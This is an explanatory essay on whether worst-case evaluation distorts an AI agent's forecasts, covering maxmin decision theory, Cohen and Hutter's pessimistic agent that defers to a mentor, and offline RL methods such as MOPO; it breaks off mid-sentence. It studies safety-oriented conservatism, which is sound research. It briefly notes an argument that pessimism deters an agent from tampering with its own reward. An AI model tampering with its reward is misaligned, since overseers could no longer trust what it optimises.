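# Whether worst-case evaluation leaks into an AI agent's predictions about its environment

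## Acting on the worst case and expecting the worst case

Worst-case evaluation is a method of choosing under uncertainty. An agent that uses it keeps a set of plausible models of the world instead of a single best guess, and scores each plan by its expected payoff under the model where that plan does worst. The statistician Abraham Wald set out a rule of this kind in 1950, and economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have since built their own versions. The method appeals to designers of AI agents because an agent that uses it avoids plans that would end badly if its best guess turned out wrong.

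An agent can act on the worst case without expecting it, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. But to find the worst case, the agent has to compute a model in which things go badly, and that model produces predictions like any other. If those predictions affect what the agent believes or tells people, it will expect hostility from people who mean no harm.

A forecast is the probability an agent gives to an event when only accuracy matters. A plan is a course of action whose payoff depends on how the world turns out, and an evaluation is the score the agent gives to a plan. A report is the probability the agent tells someone else, which may differ from its forecast. A leak is a change in the agent's forecasts or reports caused by its worst-case evaluation rather than by evidence. For example, if the payoffs change while everything the agent has observed stays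 the same, its evaluations should change, but a change in its forecasts would be a leak.

### The maxmin rule

The usual economic formulation of worst-case evaluation grew out of a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but the subject isn't told the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits these preferences, because they imply that red and black each have a probability below one half, and the two must add up to one.

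Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that the subject has too little information to settle on one probability for urn B, so keeps several and rates each bet by its lowest expected utility among them. The resulting maxmin rule is to choose the plan $a$ that maximizes

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]$$

where $u$ measures how much the agent values each outcome and $C$ is its credal set, the set of probability distributions that it keeps in place of a single one. The set is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and any mixture of two of its members. For a single yes-or-no event that makes it an interval of probabilities.

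In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. The two most important are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff never reverses their ranking. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as well, since one may do well where the other does badly. Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, its preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

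*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) explains the formula to machine-learning readers through the metaphor of a game against a malignant Nature, which moves after the agent has chosen. Infra-Bayesian theory has a similar figure called Murphy. The metaphor is helpful but could be slightly misleading, because an agent can take the minimum in the formula without believing that it has an adversary.

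### One person, two probabilities

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to share a task with a person it barely knows. Its reference model, which is its best single model of the world before any pessimistic change, gives a 5% probability that the person is hostile. The agent doesn't trust that figure much and considers anything from 2% to 40% plausible. Sharing is worth 10 if the person helps and −20 if the person is hostile. Working alone is worth 2 either way. The agent can also buy an insurance policy that costs 3 and pays 10 if the person proves hostile. For now, the agent can pick only one of these options, and $p$ is the probability of hostility.

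| Plan | Expected payoff | At 2% | At 5% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the task | 10 − 30p | 9.4 | 8.5 | −2 |
| Work alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy the insurance | 10p − 3 | −2.8 | −2.5 | 1 |

Sharing scores 8.5 under the reference model, well above the other options. Under the maxmin rule, sharing scores −2 and the insurance scores −2.8, so the agent works alone, which scores higher than either.

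Sharing does worst when hostility is common, so the agent evaluates it using a 40% probability of hostility. Insurance does worst when hostility is rare, because the agent then pays the premium for nothing, so the agent evaluates it using 2%. The agent has used two probabilities for the same event in one decision. They can't both be its forecast, and neither has to be. The worst-case model is the member of the set that gives a particular plan its lowest value, so it can differ between plans.

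*Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* (Ilut and Schneider, 2022), a review of economic applications, makes the same point with rising seas. When climate models disagree, an agent who would lose from a rise evaluates insurance as if the rise were fairly likely, while an agent who would gain behaves as if climate change had little effect. This dependence on the plan also makes the Ellsberg choices possible, because the subject evaluates a bet on black as if the urn held few black balls and a bet on red as if it held few red ones.

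The agent applies the worst case to the whole plan rather than to each part separately. If it can both share the task and insure it, the combination is worth 7 − 20p, which is lowest at 40%, where it equals −1. On its own, the insurance policy was worth least at 2%, but in this plan it is evaluated at 40%, where it raises the plan's value from −2 to −1. Working alone still scores higher. A list of "the probabilities this agent uses" would therefore have to specify the combination of actions for each entry.

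Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that an agent using the maxmin rule still has the whole set of probabilities as its belief, so critics who call the rule paranoid mistake the minimizing probability for a genuine belief. They may fairly criticize the agent's behaviour, though. Here the agent gives up 6.5 units of expected payoff on its reference model, which is a large loss to accept for protection against a possibility it may not take very seriously.

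*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses one credal set to rank plans in two ways, which helps show how much of the agent's choice depends on caution. The first ranks one plan above another only if every distribution in the set does. The second is the maxmin ranking. Working alone ranks above buying the insurance at every probability between 2% and 40%, so that result doesn't depend on pessimism. The order of sharing and working alone changes with the probability, so only the maxmin ranking decides between them.

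A maxmin agent doesn't necessarily have a sound forecast, because the 5% isn't part of the formula. An agent built from the formula alone has only an interval and a procedure for finding the bad end of it. If a user asks how likely hostility is, the honest answer may be "between 2% and 40%". Some related rules do include a reference distribution and penalize models that deviate from it. As Bariletto and colleagues note, a larger set of probabilities can mean that the agent knows less or that it is more cautious, so a set inferred from behaviour may mix the two. Nehring similarly objects to treating the set as the agent's beliefs, because it can overstate or understate how unsure the agent is.

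Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that what this literature calls "beliefs" has little to do with beliefs as economists use the word, because it lacks a useful notion of updating. For a related model, in which the agent may leave some plans unranked, Nehring names applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately as a natural candidate for updating. Suppose helpful people keep a promise 90% of the time and hostile people 30% of the time, and the agent watches this person keep a promise to somebody else. The 2% to 40% range for the probability that the person is hostile becomes roughly 0.7% to 18%, and the reference forecast falls from 5% to 1.7%. Sharing is now worth about 4.5 at worst, so the agent shares. The example shows that an agent can choose by the worst case and still learn from evidence in the ordinary way, though it doesn't resolve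 every difficulty about planning over time with a set of beliefs.

### What the choice gives away

A serious counterpoint is that an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would also decline to share if it believed the probability of hostility was between about 27% and 40%. (Sharing is worth less than 2 once $p$ passes 8/30.) Someone who sees only the refusal therefore can't tell a cautious agent that puts the probability at 5% from an expected-utility maximizer that puts it at 35%.

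The coincidence doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, study an investor who knows the interest rate on safe savings but knows only a range for a stock's average return. The investor evaluates buying the stock as if its average return were at the bottom of the range, and betting against it as if the return were at the top. When the interest rate lies inside the range, both look bad, so the investor does neither. Lin and Riedel prove that this investor follows the same policy as an expected-utility maximizer who believes the stock's average return equals the interest rate. This belief, which is generally at neither end of the range, is the one under which the best available policy is worth least. In the sharing example, the same calculation gives any probability from about 27% to 40%.

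Yet Lin and Riedel also warn that the two investors' demands can differ. If the interest rate moves within the range, the belief that would explain the cautious investor's behaviour changes too, while an ordinary investor's view of the stock would not. The sharing example allows a similar test. If the maxmin agent can add the insurance to a day of working alone, it still declines. This rules out any single belief that puts hostility above 30%, because an agent with that belief would find the policy worth its price. If the payoff of working alone is then cut from 2 to 0, the maxmin agent still works alone, because sharing still scores −2, but an agent that put hostility between 27% and 30% would switch to sharing. No single fixed belief explains both refusals. Telling the two agents apart by their choices therefore takes several choices, with the evidence held constant between them.

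### Three routes for a leak

The simplest way for worst-case evaluation to affect predictions is for the agent to take its forecasts directly from the worst-case model. Suppose the agent computes a 40% chance of hostility in order to score sharing. If a user then asks how likely the person is to be hostile, the agent answers 40%, even though it has no new evidence. The direction of the error depends on the plan. An agent considering the insurance would answer 2% and sound naively trusting. The agent overestimates hostility when it is considering a plan that hostile people could spoil. That probably describes most plans for an assistant that works with people, though the example gives no reason to think it must describe all of them.

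Another route is carry-over. Some cautious agents tilt a single distribution instead of looking for a minimum over a fixed set. They reweight probabilities towards outcomes they value less, then rescale them to sum to one. Carry-over occurs when the agent uses the tilted probability as its starting belief for the next update. Suppose tilting raises the 5% to 40%, and the agent then watches the person keep a promise, with the same odds as before. Starting from 40%, it arrives at 18%, where the evidence supports 1.7%. If it tilts by the same factor again before a second kept promise, it ends at 48%, far above the 5% it began with, where the evidence supports about 0.6%. This is a toy example, but some models in economic theory also have distorted beliefs that persist over time. In *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing model an investor whose distorted beliefs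 become a state variable that drives its portfolio decisions.

The remaining route is missing evidence, which requires no error in calculation. A false fear persists because caution prevents the observation that would refute it. The agent that works alone never finds out whether the person would have helped, so its range is still 2% to 40% the next day.

In an example from *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015), a player can take a safe payoff of a little over 1 or enter one of two guessing games against opponents drawn from a large population. The small game pays 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the large game pays 4 or 0. A player with any single belief about the opponents expects at least 2 from the large game by guessing the side it thinks likelier, so it never takes the safe payoff. A maxmin player who has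 always taken the safe payoff has learned nothing about how opponents play and still considers every pattern of play possible. It therefore values a guess at 0 in the large game and 1 in the small game, and takes the safe payoff again. The example excludes randomizing. A player who could commit to a coin flip in the large game would expect 2 whatever the opponents did. More generally, the paper shows that a wider range of behaviour can sustain itself in this way as players become more averse to uncertainty. Caution may well fade when data arrive. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), an agent worries less that its models are wrong when one of them has explained past observations well. However, an agent that avoids a person gathers few observations for any model to explain.

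Missing evidence fits the definition of a leak less well than the others do. Worst-case evaluation prevents the agent from getting the experience that would have lowered its 5% estimate, but never raises the estimate. An observer who checked the agent's reasoning at any one moment would find nothing wrong.

People seem to do something similar. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's psychology experiment *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when paid for accurate estimates. Participants who learned how each stranger would have behaved, whether or not they had chosen to trust, became less cynical than those who got no feedback or got it only after trusting. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* presents this alongside an explanation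 from error management theory, that people underestimate others' trustworthiness to avoid costly mistakes. That would be a leak in the estimate itself, because the cost of a mistake would lower the estimate without any evidence that people are less trustworthy. Both explanations could be true of the same person, but the feedback result suggests that people are too cynical at least partly because they don't find out how those they distrusted would have behaved.

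## A pessimistic Bayesian agent that defers to a mentor

In the sharing example, the agent that worked alone never saw the evidence that could have changed its beliefs. This can also happen to an agent with one ordinary set of beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent precisely enough to prove which of its false pessimistic beliefs will fade and which may last. Because nobody can list every catastrophe in advance, they made the agent reluctant to do anything new, so that it would avoid causing disasters nobody had described to it.

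The agent is a reinforcement learner. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and it tries to earn as much reward as it can over time. At some steps it lets a mentor choose the action instead. The mentor can be a human or an existing policy that the designers trust. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.

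### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinitely long. Given the history and a proposed action, each world-model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that situations repeat, or that an agent can recover from its mistakes, but Cohen and Hutter assume neither. Each model $\nu$ has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, the probability that the agent initially gives to its being true. The agent revises these weights by Bayes' rule:

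$$w(\nu \mid h) \propto w(\nu)\prod_{k}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h_{<k}$ is the part of it before step $k$, and $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward at step $k$. A model's weight rises relative to another's when it gave a higher probability to what the agent then saw. The formula has no term for caution, and it takes the agent's actions as given, so avoiding a supposed danger can't by itself make the agent believe the danger is real.

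Caution enters when the agent evaluates policies. The designers choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the world-models by their current weight and keeps the heaviest, stopping as soon as their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu \in M_\beta(h)} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

where $M_\beta(h)$ is the set of models it kept and $V$ is the average future reward that a policy $\pi$ would earn under a model, with later rewards counting for less. This is the maxmin rule, applied to a set that changes as evidence comes in. The cutoff at $\beta$ keeps the agent from worrying about everything it can imagine. Some older learning algorithms did consider every possible outcome, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 that found such extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

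The agent takes the minimum only after it has updated its weights, and the result never feeds back into them. Taking the minimum therefore doesn't make the agent believe there is an adversary in its environment, although they remark that the formula makes it look that way. If one of the world-models does contain an adversary, its weight depends only on its prior and the evidence.

### A fear with 8% of the weight

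Suppose the agent is again deciding whether to share its work with a person it barely knows. Four world-models remain, and they make the same predictions about what happens if the agent works alone.

| World-model | Weight | Value of working alone | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is helpful | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The person is helpful but slow | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The person ruins the work, and reward is zero forever | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0 |
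| The person is brilliant | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1 |

With $\beta$ at 0.95, the agent keeps the helpful and slow models, whose weights sum to 0.90, and then adds the ruin model, which brings the total to 0.98. That exceeds $\beta$, so the agent ignores the brilliant model. In the worst case, sharing is worth 0 and working alone is worth 0.6, so the agent works alone. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the same weights would average over all four models, value sharing at 0.81, and share.

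If a user asked how likely sharing was to end in ruin, the pessimistic agent could read the answer, 8%, from its weights. The ruin model determines what the agent does, but this doesn't increase the model's weight.

The cutoff makes the agent's caution rather abrupt. A model with a weight above $1-\beta$ always stays in the set, because the combined weight of the others can't exceed $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.95, a 6% chance of ruin counts for as much as a 60% chance. If the ruin model had the 2% weight and the brilliant model the 8%, the agent would ignore the danger and share. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.85 would have the same effect, because the agent would then keep only the helpful and slow models.

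### When the agent asks

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on a mentor to learn about actions it won't try itself. It keeps a second set of weights, over models of how the mentor behaves, and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, each with a probability equal to its current weight, and calculates how much reward the modelled mentor's policy would get in that world. The agent defers if this exceeds the worst-case score of its own best policy by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy open to it has a worst-case score of zero.

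The agent estimates how well the mentor would do by drawing models in proportion to their weight, a technique called Thompson sampling. This estimate reflects the agent's actual beliefs. The agent uses the worst-case minimum only as the score that the mentor's estimate must beat for the agent to defer.

Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would share the task from now on, and that the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. If the agent draws the helpful model, the mentor's figure is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.6, so the margin is smaller than the difference 15% of the time. This chance is 10% for the slow model, 20% for the brilliant one and zero for the ruin model. Weighted by how likely the agent is to draw each model, the chances average about 13%, so the agent would wait eight steps on average before deferring. The mentor then shares. If the person turns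 out to be harmless and any reward arrives, the ruin model's weight drops to zero, because no further reward was possible under that model. Sharing is now worth at least 0.8, and the agent shares without help from then on.

If the mentor would also work alone, however, the mentor's figure is 0.6 under every model. That never exceeds 0.6 plus a positive margin, so the agent never asks the mentor, and the 8% does not change.

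A more pessimistic agent can also defer to its mentor more often. Suppose a higher $\beta$ added another model, of negligible weight, in which working alone was worth only 0.3. Deferring would then have a lower value to exceed, and the chance of deferring to a mentor who shares would roughly double, to 27%. The agent would therefore get the evidence about sharing sooner.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time, and that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of one half. Because the mentor tries both actions, the agent has evidence about both, and it comes to choose the better one more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

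These results assume that the mentor's policy is on the agent's list of mentor-models. Some such assumption is probably unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Both problems disappear in the long run if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn if there were no danger.

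### Fears that experience removes

When a false fear concerns something the agent actually does, ordinary learning removes it. Suppose strangers tamper with the agent's files on one day in twenty, but under a model with 8% of the weight, the rate is one day in five. The agent works alone for sixty days and sees three incidents, the number expected at the true rate. If the rest of the weight was on the true rate, the alarming model's weight falls to about 0.03%. That model drops out of the set, and the agent stops planning around it.

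Cohen and Hutter prove a general version of this, which they call the Merging of Top Opinions lemma. They measure the gap between two models by the largest difference in the probabilities the models give to any future event, however distant. If the true model has some prior weight, then with probability one the gap between the truth and every model in the agent's set shrinks to zero. Roughly, this is because either a wrong model's predictions converge to the true ones or its weight falls towards zero, and eventually no model whose weight is falling this way has enough to be in the set.

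Applied to the agent, the lemma covers on-policy prediction, which means predicting what follows the actions the agent actually takes. In the long run, even the worst model in the set makes these predictions accurately. The simplest kind of leak, in which an agent takes its forecasts directly from the worst-case model, would therefore do little lasting damage to this agent's on-policy predictions. A related lemma extends the result to policies the agent follows only some of the time, including the mentor's experiments, as long as the chance of following them doesn't shrink to zero.

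The lemma gives no speed, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, supply one for short-range forecasts. Even if an event never happens in the true environment, a Bayesian agent may give it some probability of happening at the next step. The expected sum of these probabilities over an unlimited life is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, whatever policy the agent follows, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight on the true environment. If that weight is 1%, the bound is about 4.6, so the agent can't keep forecasting a 10% chance every day of an attack that never happens. Forecasts about the whole future are harder to correct. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that confidence in a statement such as "no future reward will be negative" can grow more slowly than any computable function.

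### Fears that nothing tests

None of this helps with actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes. Cohen and Hutter rely on this gap for their main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before.

For any such event $E$, the proof constructs a world-model $\mu_E$ that matches the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. If $E$ is "the agent shares its work with this person", then $\mu_E$ is a world just like the true one except that sharing permanently ends all reward. Every observation the agent makes before $E$ is equally probable under both models, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor. The weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$ therefore stays the same until $E$ happens.

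The absolute weight of $\mu_E$ can even rise. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.40 and $\mu_E$ with 0.08, and years of ordinary experience eliminate every other model. The ratio between the two stays the same, but they now share all the weight, so the probability of ruin rises from 8% to 17%. The agent has handled its evidence correctly, yet it has become more suspicious of a harmless person because the eliminated models were wrong about something else.

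While $\mu_E$ weighs more than $1-\beta$, it stays in the set, and any policy that would cause $E$ immediately has a worst-case score of zero. Either the agent has a policy with a better score, which it prefers, or all its policies score zero and it defers to the mentor. The agent can cause $E$ only if the weight of $\mu_E$ at some point falls to $1-\beta$ or below. Because the ratio is fixed, this requires the weight of the truth to fall in the same proportion, through a run of misleading observations. The chance that the truth ever falls to a fraction $f$ of its starting weight is at most $f$. This gives the theorem's bound:

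$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

If the prior weight $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.08, the guaranteed probability is 0.375 when $\beta$ is 0.95, 0.875 when it is 0.99, and 0.9875 when it is 0.999. The true probability may be much higher than these minimums. When $\beta$ is below 0.92, the bound guarantees nothing. Events that need a longer description will usually have a $\mu_E$ with a lower prior weight, and so need a higher $\beta$ for the same guarantee. With a prior weight of 0.001, a guaranteed probability of 0.99 requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999.

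The theorem applies to any event that the agent's world-models have the computing resources to detect, whether or not it is bad. Designers therefore don't need to define "catastrophe" for the agent, but for the same reason the agent is wary of harmless novelties. For every person it hasn't dealt with, its list of world-models includes one in which dealing with them ends in disaster, and its experience with other people may not count against that model.

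An agent can also have a fear of this kind without worst-case evaluation. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs one for AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its average reward over all computable environments, rather than its minimum. Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary policy and give AIXI a "dogmatic prior", with most of the weight on a model in which any departure from that policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the policy's expected reward isn't close to zero, AIXI follows it, and the weight on the feared model stays constant. They note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

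In their construction, a fear can need more than 90% of the weight to stop the agent from testing it. Under worst-case evaluation, a much weaker fear is enough. In the sharing example, an ordinary Bayesian agent would refuse to share only if it put the chance of ruin above about 32%, whereas the pessimistic agent with a $\beta$ of 0.95 refuses at anything over 5%.

The usual remedy for a dogmatic prior is to add exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. Cohen and Hutter use the same kind of sampling but have the mentor explore instead of the agent. They had good reason to do so because, as Ebtekar and Cohen explain, an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

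### Does caution change the forecast?

This agent has no leak by the definition used so far. Its weights depend on its prior and its history, and $\beta$ appears in neither, so two copies with different values of $\beta$ make the same forecasts from the same history. However pessimistic a copy is, it also drops the ruin model as soon as it reads a record of someone else sharing safely with the person, provided that under its world-models the record is evidence about what would happen to it.

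Over a lifetime, though, two copies won't have the same history. Suppose the person is helpful. A copy with a $\beta$ of 0.85 shares on the first day and abandons the ruin model. A copy with a $\beta$ of 0.95, whose mentor also works alone, still gives ruin an 8% chance ten years later. Their forecasts differ only because they saw different evidence, but they saw different evidence because one was more cautious. Evaluation and forecasting are therefore separate at each step but not over time. For the person under suspicion, the result is much the same as if the agent had exaggerated the danger, but here there's an obvious remedy, which is to show the agent the evidence it has missed.

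Such a fear would be hard to find by checking the agent's track record, because a forecast about sharing can't be compared with what happened if nobody ever shares. The agent could be wrong about everyone it avoids even if its forecasts about everything it does are perfectly calibrated.

Economic theory offers some support for the cure. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who repeatedly meet strangers from a large population and see only part of what their opponents do. More informative feedback shrinks the range of behaviour that untested beliefs can sustain. Battigalli and colleagues found that more caution always widens this range, but Formenti shows that this can fail when players also worry that all their models are wrong. The result holds again under two further assumptions, one of which is that players can observe their own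 payoffs.

Every result above about fading fears assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list of models. If it isn't, the agent may never learn to predict even the consequences of its own routine, and the safety bound no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter answer that the list can include every world a computer program could simulate, which makes the assumption fairly mild but the agent impossible to run.

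### Attempts to make it practical

Even with a shorter list, the agent would have to weigh each model against the agent's whole history and plan over all possible futures. Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm, but it is still far too slow except for very simple sets of models. The algorithm also takes the minimum over models again at each imagined step, whereas the agent's definition takes it once for the whole future. The worst model can therefore differ from step to step, so the algorithm may judge a plan against a sequence of bad outcomes that no single model predicts.

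In the AI Alignment Forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) called the agent "definitely not tractable" and doubted how useful it would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. At a high enough $\beta$, it might never become much better than its mentor. The paper also includes an informal argument that pessimism would deter the agent from tampering with its own reward. In the post, Cohen suggests approximating the minimum with an adversary that searches for damaging world-models. *Safety cases for Pessimism* develops this idea further.

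Some later work tries to make uncertainty faster to compute. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), develops a faster form of Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function along with the uncertainty at each point. Its computing time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube of that amount. This would help a pessimistic agent judge what it doesn't know, but it isn't a working version of the 2020 agent.

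Another approach assumes more about the world. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) show that an agent can learn safely and effectively if it can consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. A model like $\mu_E$ survives because it can match the truth everywhere except on a single untried action. But if similar actions must have similar results, safe dealings with one person give the agent some evidence about the next.

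*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a pessimistic imitator, which applies the minimum more directly to the forecast. It predicts what a trusted demonstrator would do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. Suppose the demonstrator will either share or work alone, and three models put the chance of sharing at 90%, 60% and 50%. The imitator gives sharing 50% and working alone 10%. With the remaining 40% probability, it asks for help instead of choosing. The 50% and 10% are recognizable as lower bounds because they don't add up to one. If an engineer rescaled them to 83% and 17% to get a proper distribution, they would look like ordinary predictions.

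The most recent version, by Ebtekar and Cohen, replaces the minimum with an ordinary Bayesian average over world-models. Those models can include a very bad reward, $-L$, although real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to rewards near the top of the range it considers possible can gain little by trying something new and could lose a lot. If the ruin model in the sharing example predicted a reward of −99 forever instead of zero, the agent would still put the chance of ruin at 8%, but the average value of sharing would fall from 0.81 to about −7, and it would work alone. A mentor takes over when the agent expects even its best option to be worth less than −1. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

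This agent has stronger guarantees than the 2020 agent, though it still isn't computable. Over $T$ steps, the number of steps at which it falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. For a large enough $L$, it is never the first to cause a given simple event. The required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event.

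Caution and forecasting are less clearly separated here. Raising $L$ makes a feared outcome worse without making the agent think it more probable, so the extra caution affects the evaluation. But the agent also expects, with some probability, a reward that its designers know can never arrive. Asked what reward would follow from sharing, it would honestly answer about −7, although the true answer can't be below zero. It would be better to ask the agent for the probability of each outcome. As Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge, the agent also doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it won't take some harmless actions unless a mentor takes them first.

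## Offline reinforcement learning that lowers rewards or values

Cohen and Hutter's agent can't run on a real computer, but engineers have built plenty of pessimistic agents that can. Many of these use offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try out actions while it learns. Each record gives a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The records might come from a hospital, a fleet of cars or an earlier version of the same robot.

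Three research groups published MOPO, MOReL and CQL in 2020, and later work still builds on these methods. All three discourage an agent from taking actions that the recorded data seldom cover, but they differ in which learned quantities they make pessimistic. This difference affects which of the agent's predictions a user can accept without adjustment.

### Why untried actions look good

Many offline agents learn a Q-function. Its value $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, with rewards at each later step shrinking by a factor $\gamma$. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

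$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ come from a record, and $a'$ is the action that the agent's own policy would take in $s'$. If nobody in the records took $a'$ there, the target depends on a guess.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why value estimates for untried actions tend to be too high. The policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so it favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be 8, and the agent will choose an action with that estimate. An online agent would then try the action, get 5 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it, so it keeps the 8 and uses it in the training targets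 for earlier states.

Agents that can explore often inflate uncertain values on purpose, to encourage themselves to gather data. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, offline methods do the reverse and subtract more where the estimate is less certain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows why this works for a single choice. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of an action and $L(a)$ an estimate that never exceeds it. If the agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $L$, and $a^*$ is the best action, then

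$$R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*) = R(a^*) - [R(a^*) - L(a^*)].$$

The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which it underrated the best action. This bound holds however much the agent underrates the other actions, so estimates that would be very inaccurate forecasts can still lead to good choices.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) connects lowering rewards or values to the maxmin rule. Conservative methods usually maximize return under the worst, or nearly the worst, model that agrees with the records. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is a softer version of this.

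### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train a model of the environment. It consists of several neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward. They fit each network by maximum likelihood, which means finding the settings that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Pessimism comes in only afterwards, when they replace the reward with

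$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be about that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of being wrong. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns a policy from simulated experience in the model, using $\tilde r$ as the reward.

Yu and colleagues derive the penalty from a proof. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return because the model may predict the wrong next states. If every reward is between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, every state's value is between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which limits how much each wrong prediction can change the return. The proof shows that if $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99,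 so a $u$ of 0.01 lowers a step's reward by 0.99, almost the maximum reward. In practice, designers choose $\lambda$ by hand. They also have no $u$ that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error, so Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.

MOPO's penalty makes the reward pessimistic, along with any value computed from it. The model of what happens next may be inaccurate where there are few records, but the penalty doesn't push its errors towards bad outcomes. The same holds for any predictions about other people, so raising $\lambda$ can make the agent avoid a stranger without making the model predict that the stranger will do harm. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes this separation, in which the model learns independently of the goal of maximizing value, as the standard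 framework.

Because the penalty is gradual, the agent can still go beyond its records when the expected gain is large enough. In one test, the records came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task was to jump while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task. MOPO's policy averaged 4,017, and a similar method without the penalty averaged 2,971.

### MOReL: a halting state

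Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, also fit their model by maximum likelihood, but they divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. They train several networks from different starting weights and measure the largest gap between any two of their predictions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, they label the pair unknown. They then build a second model for planning:

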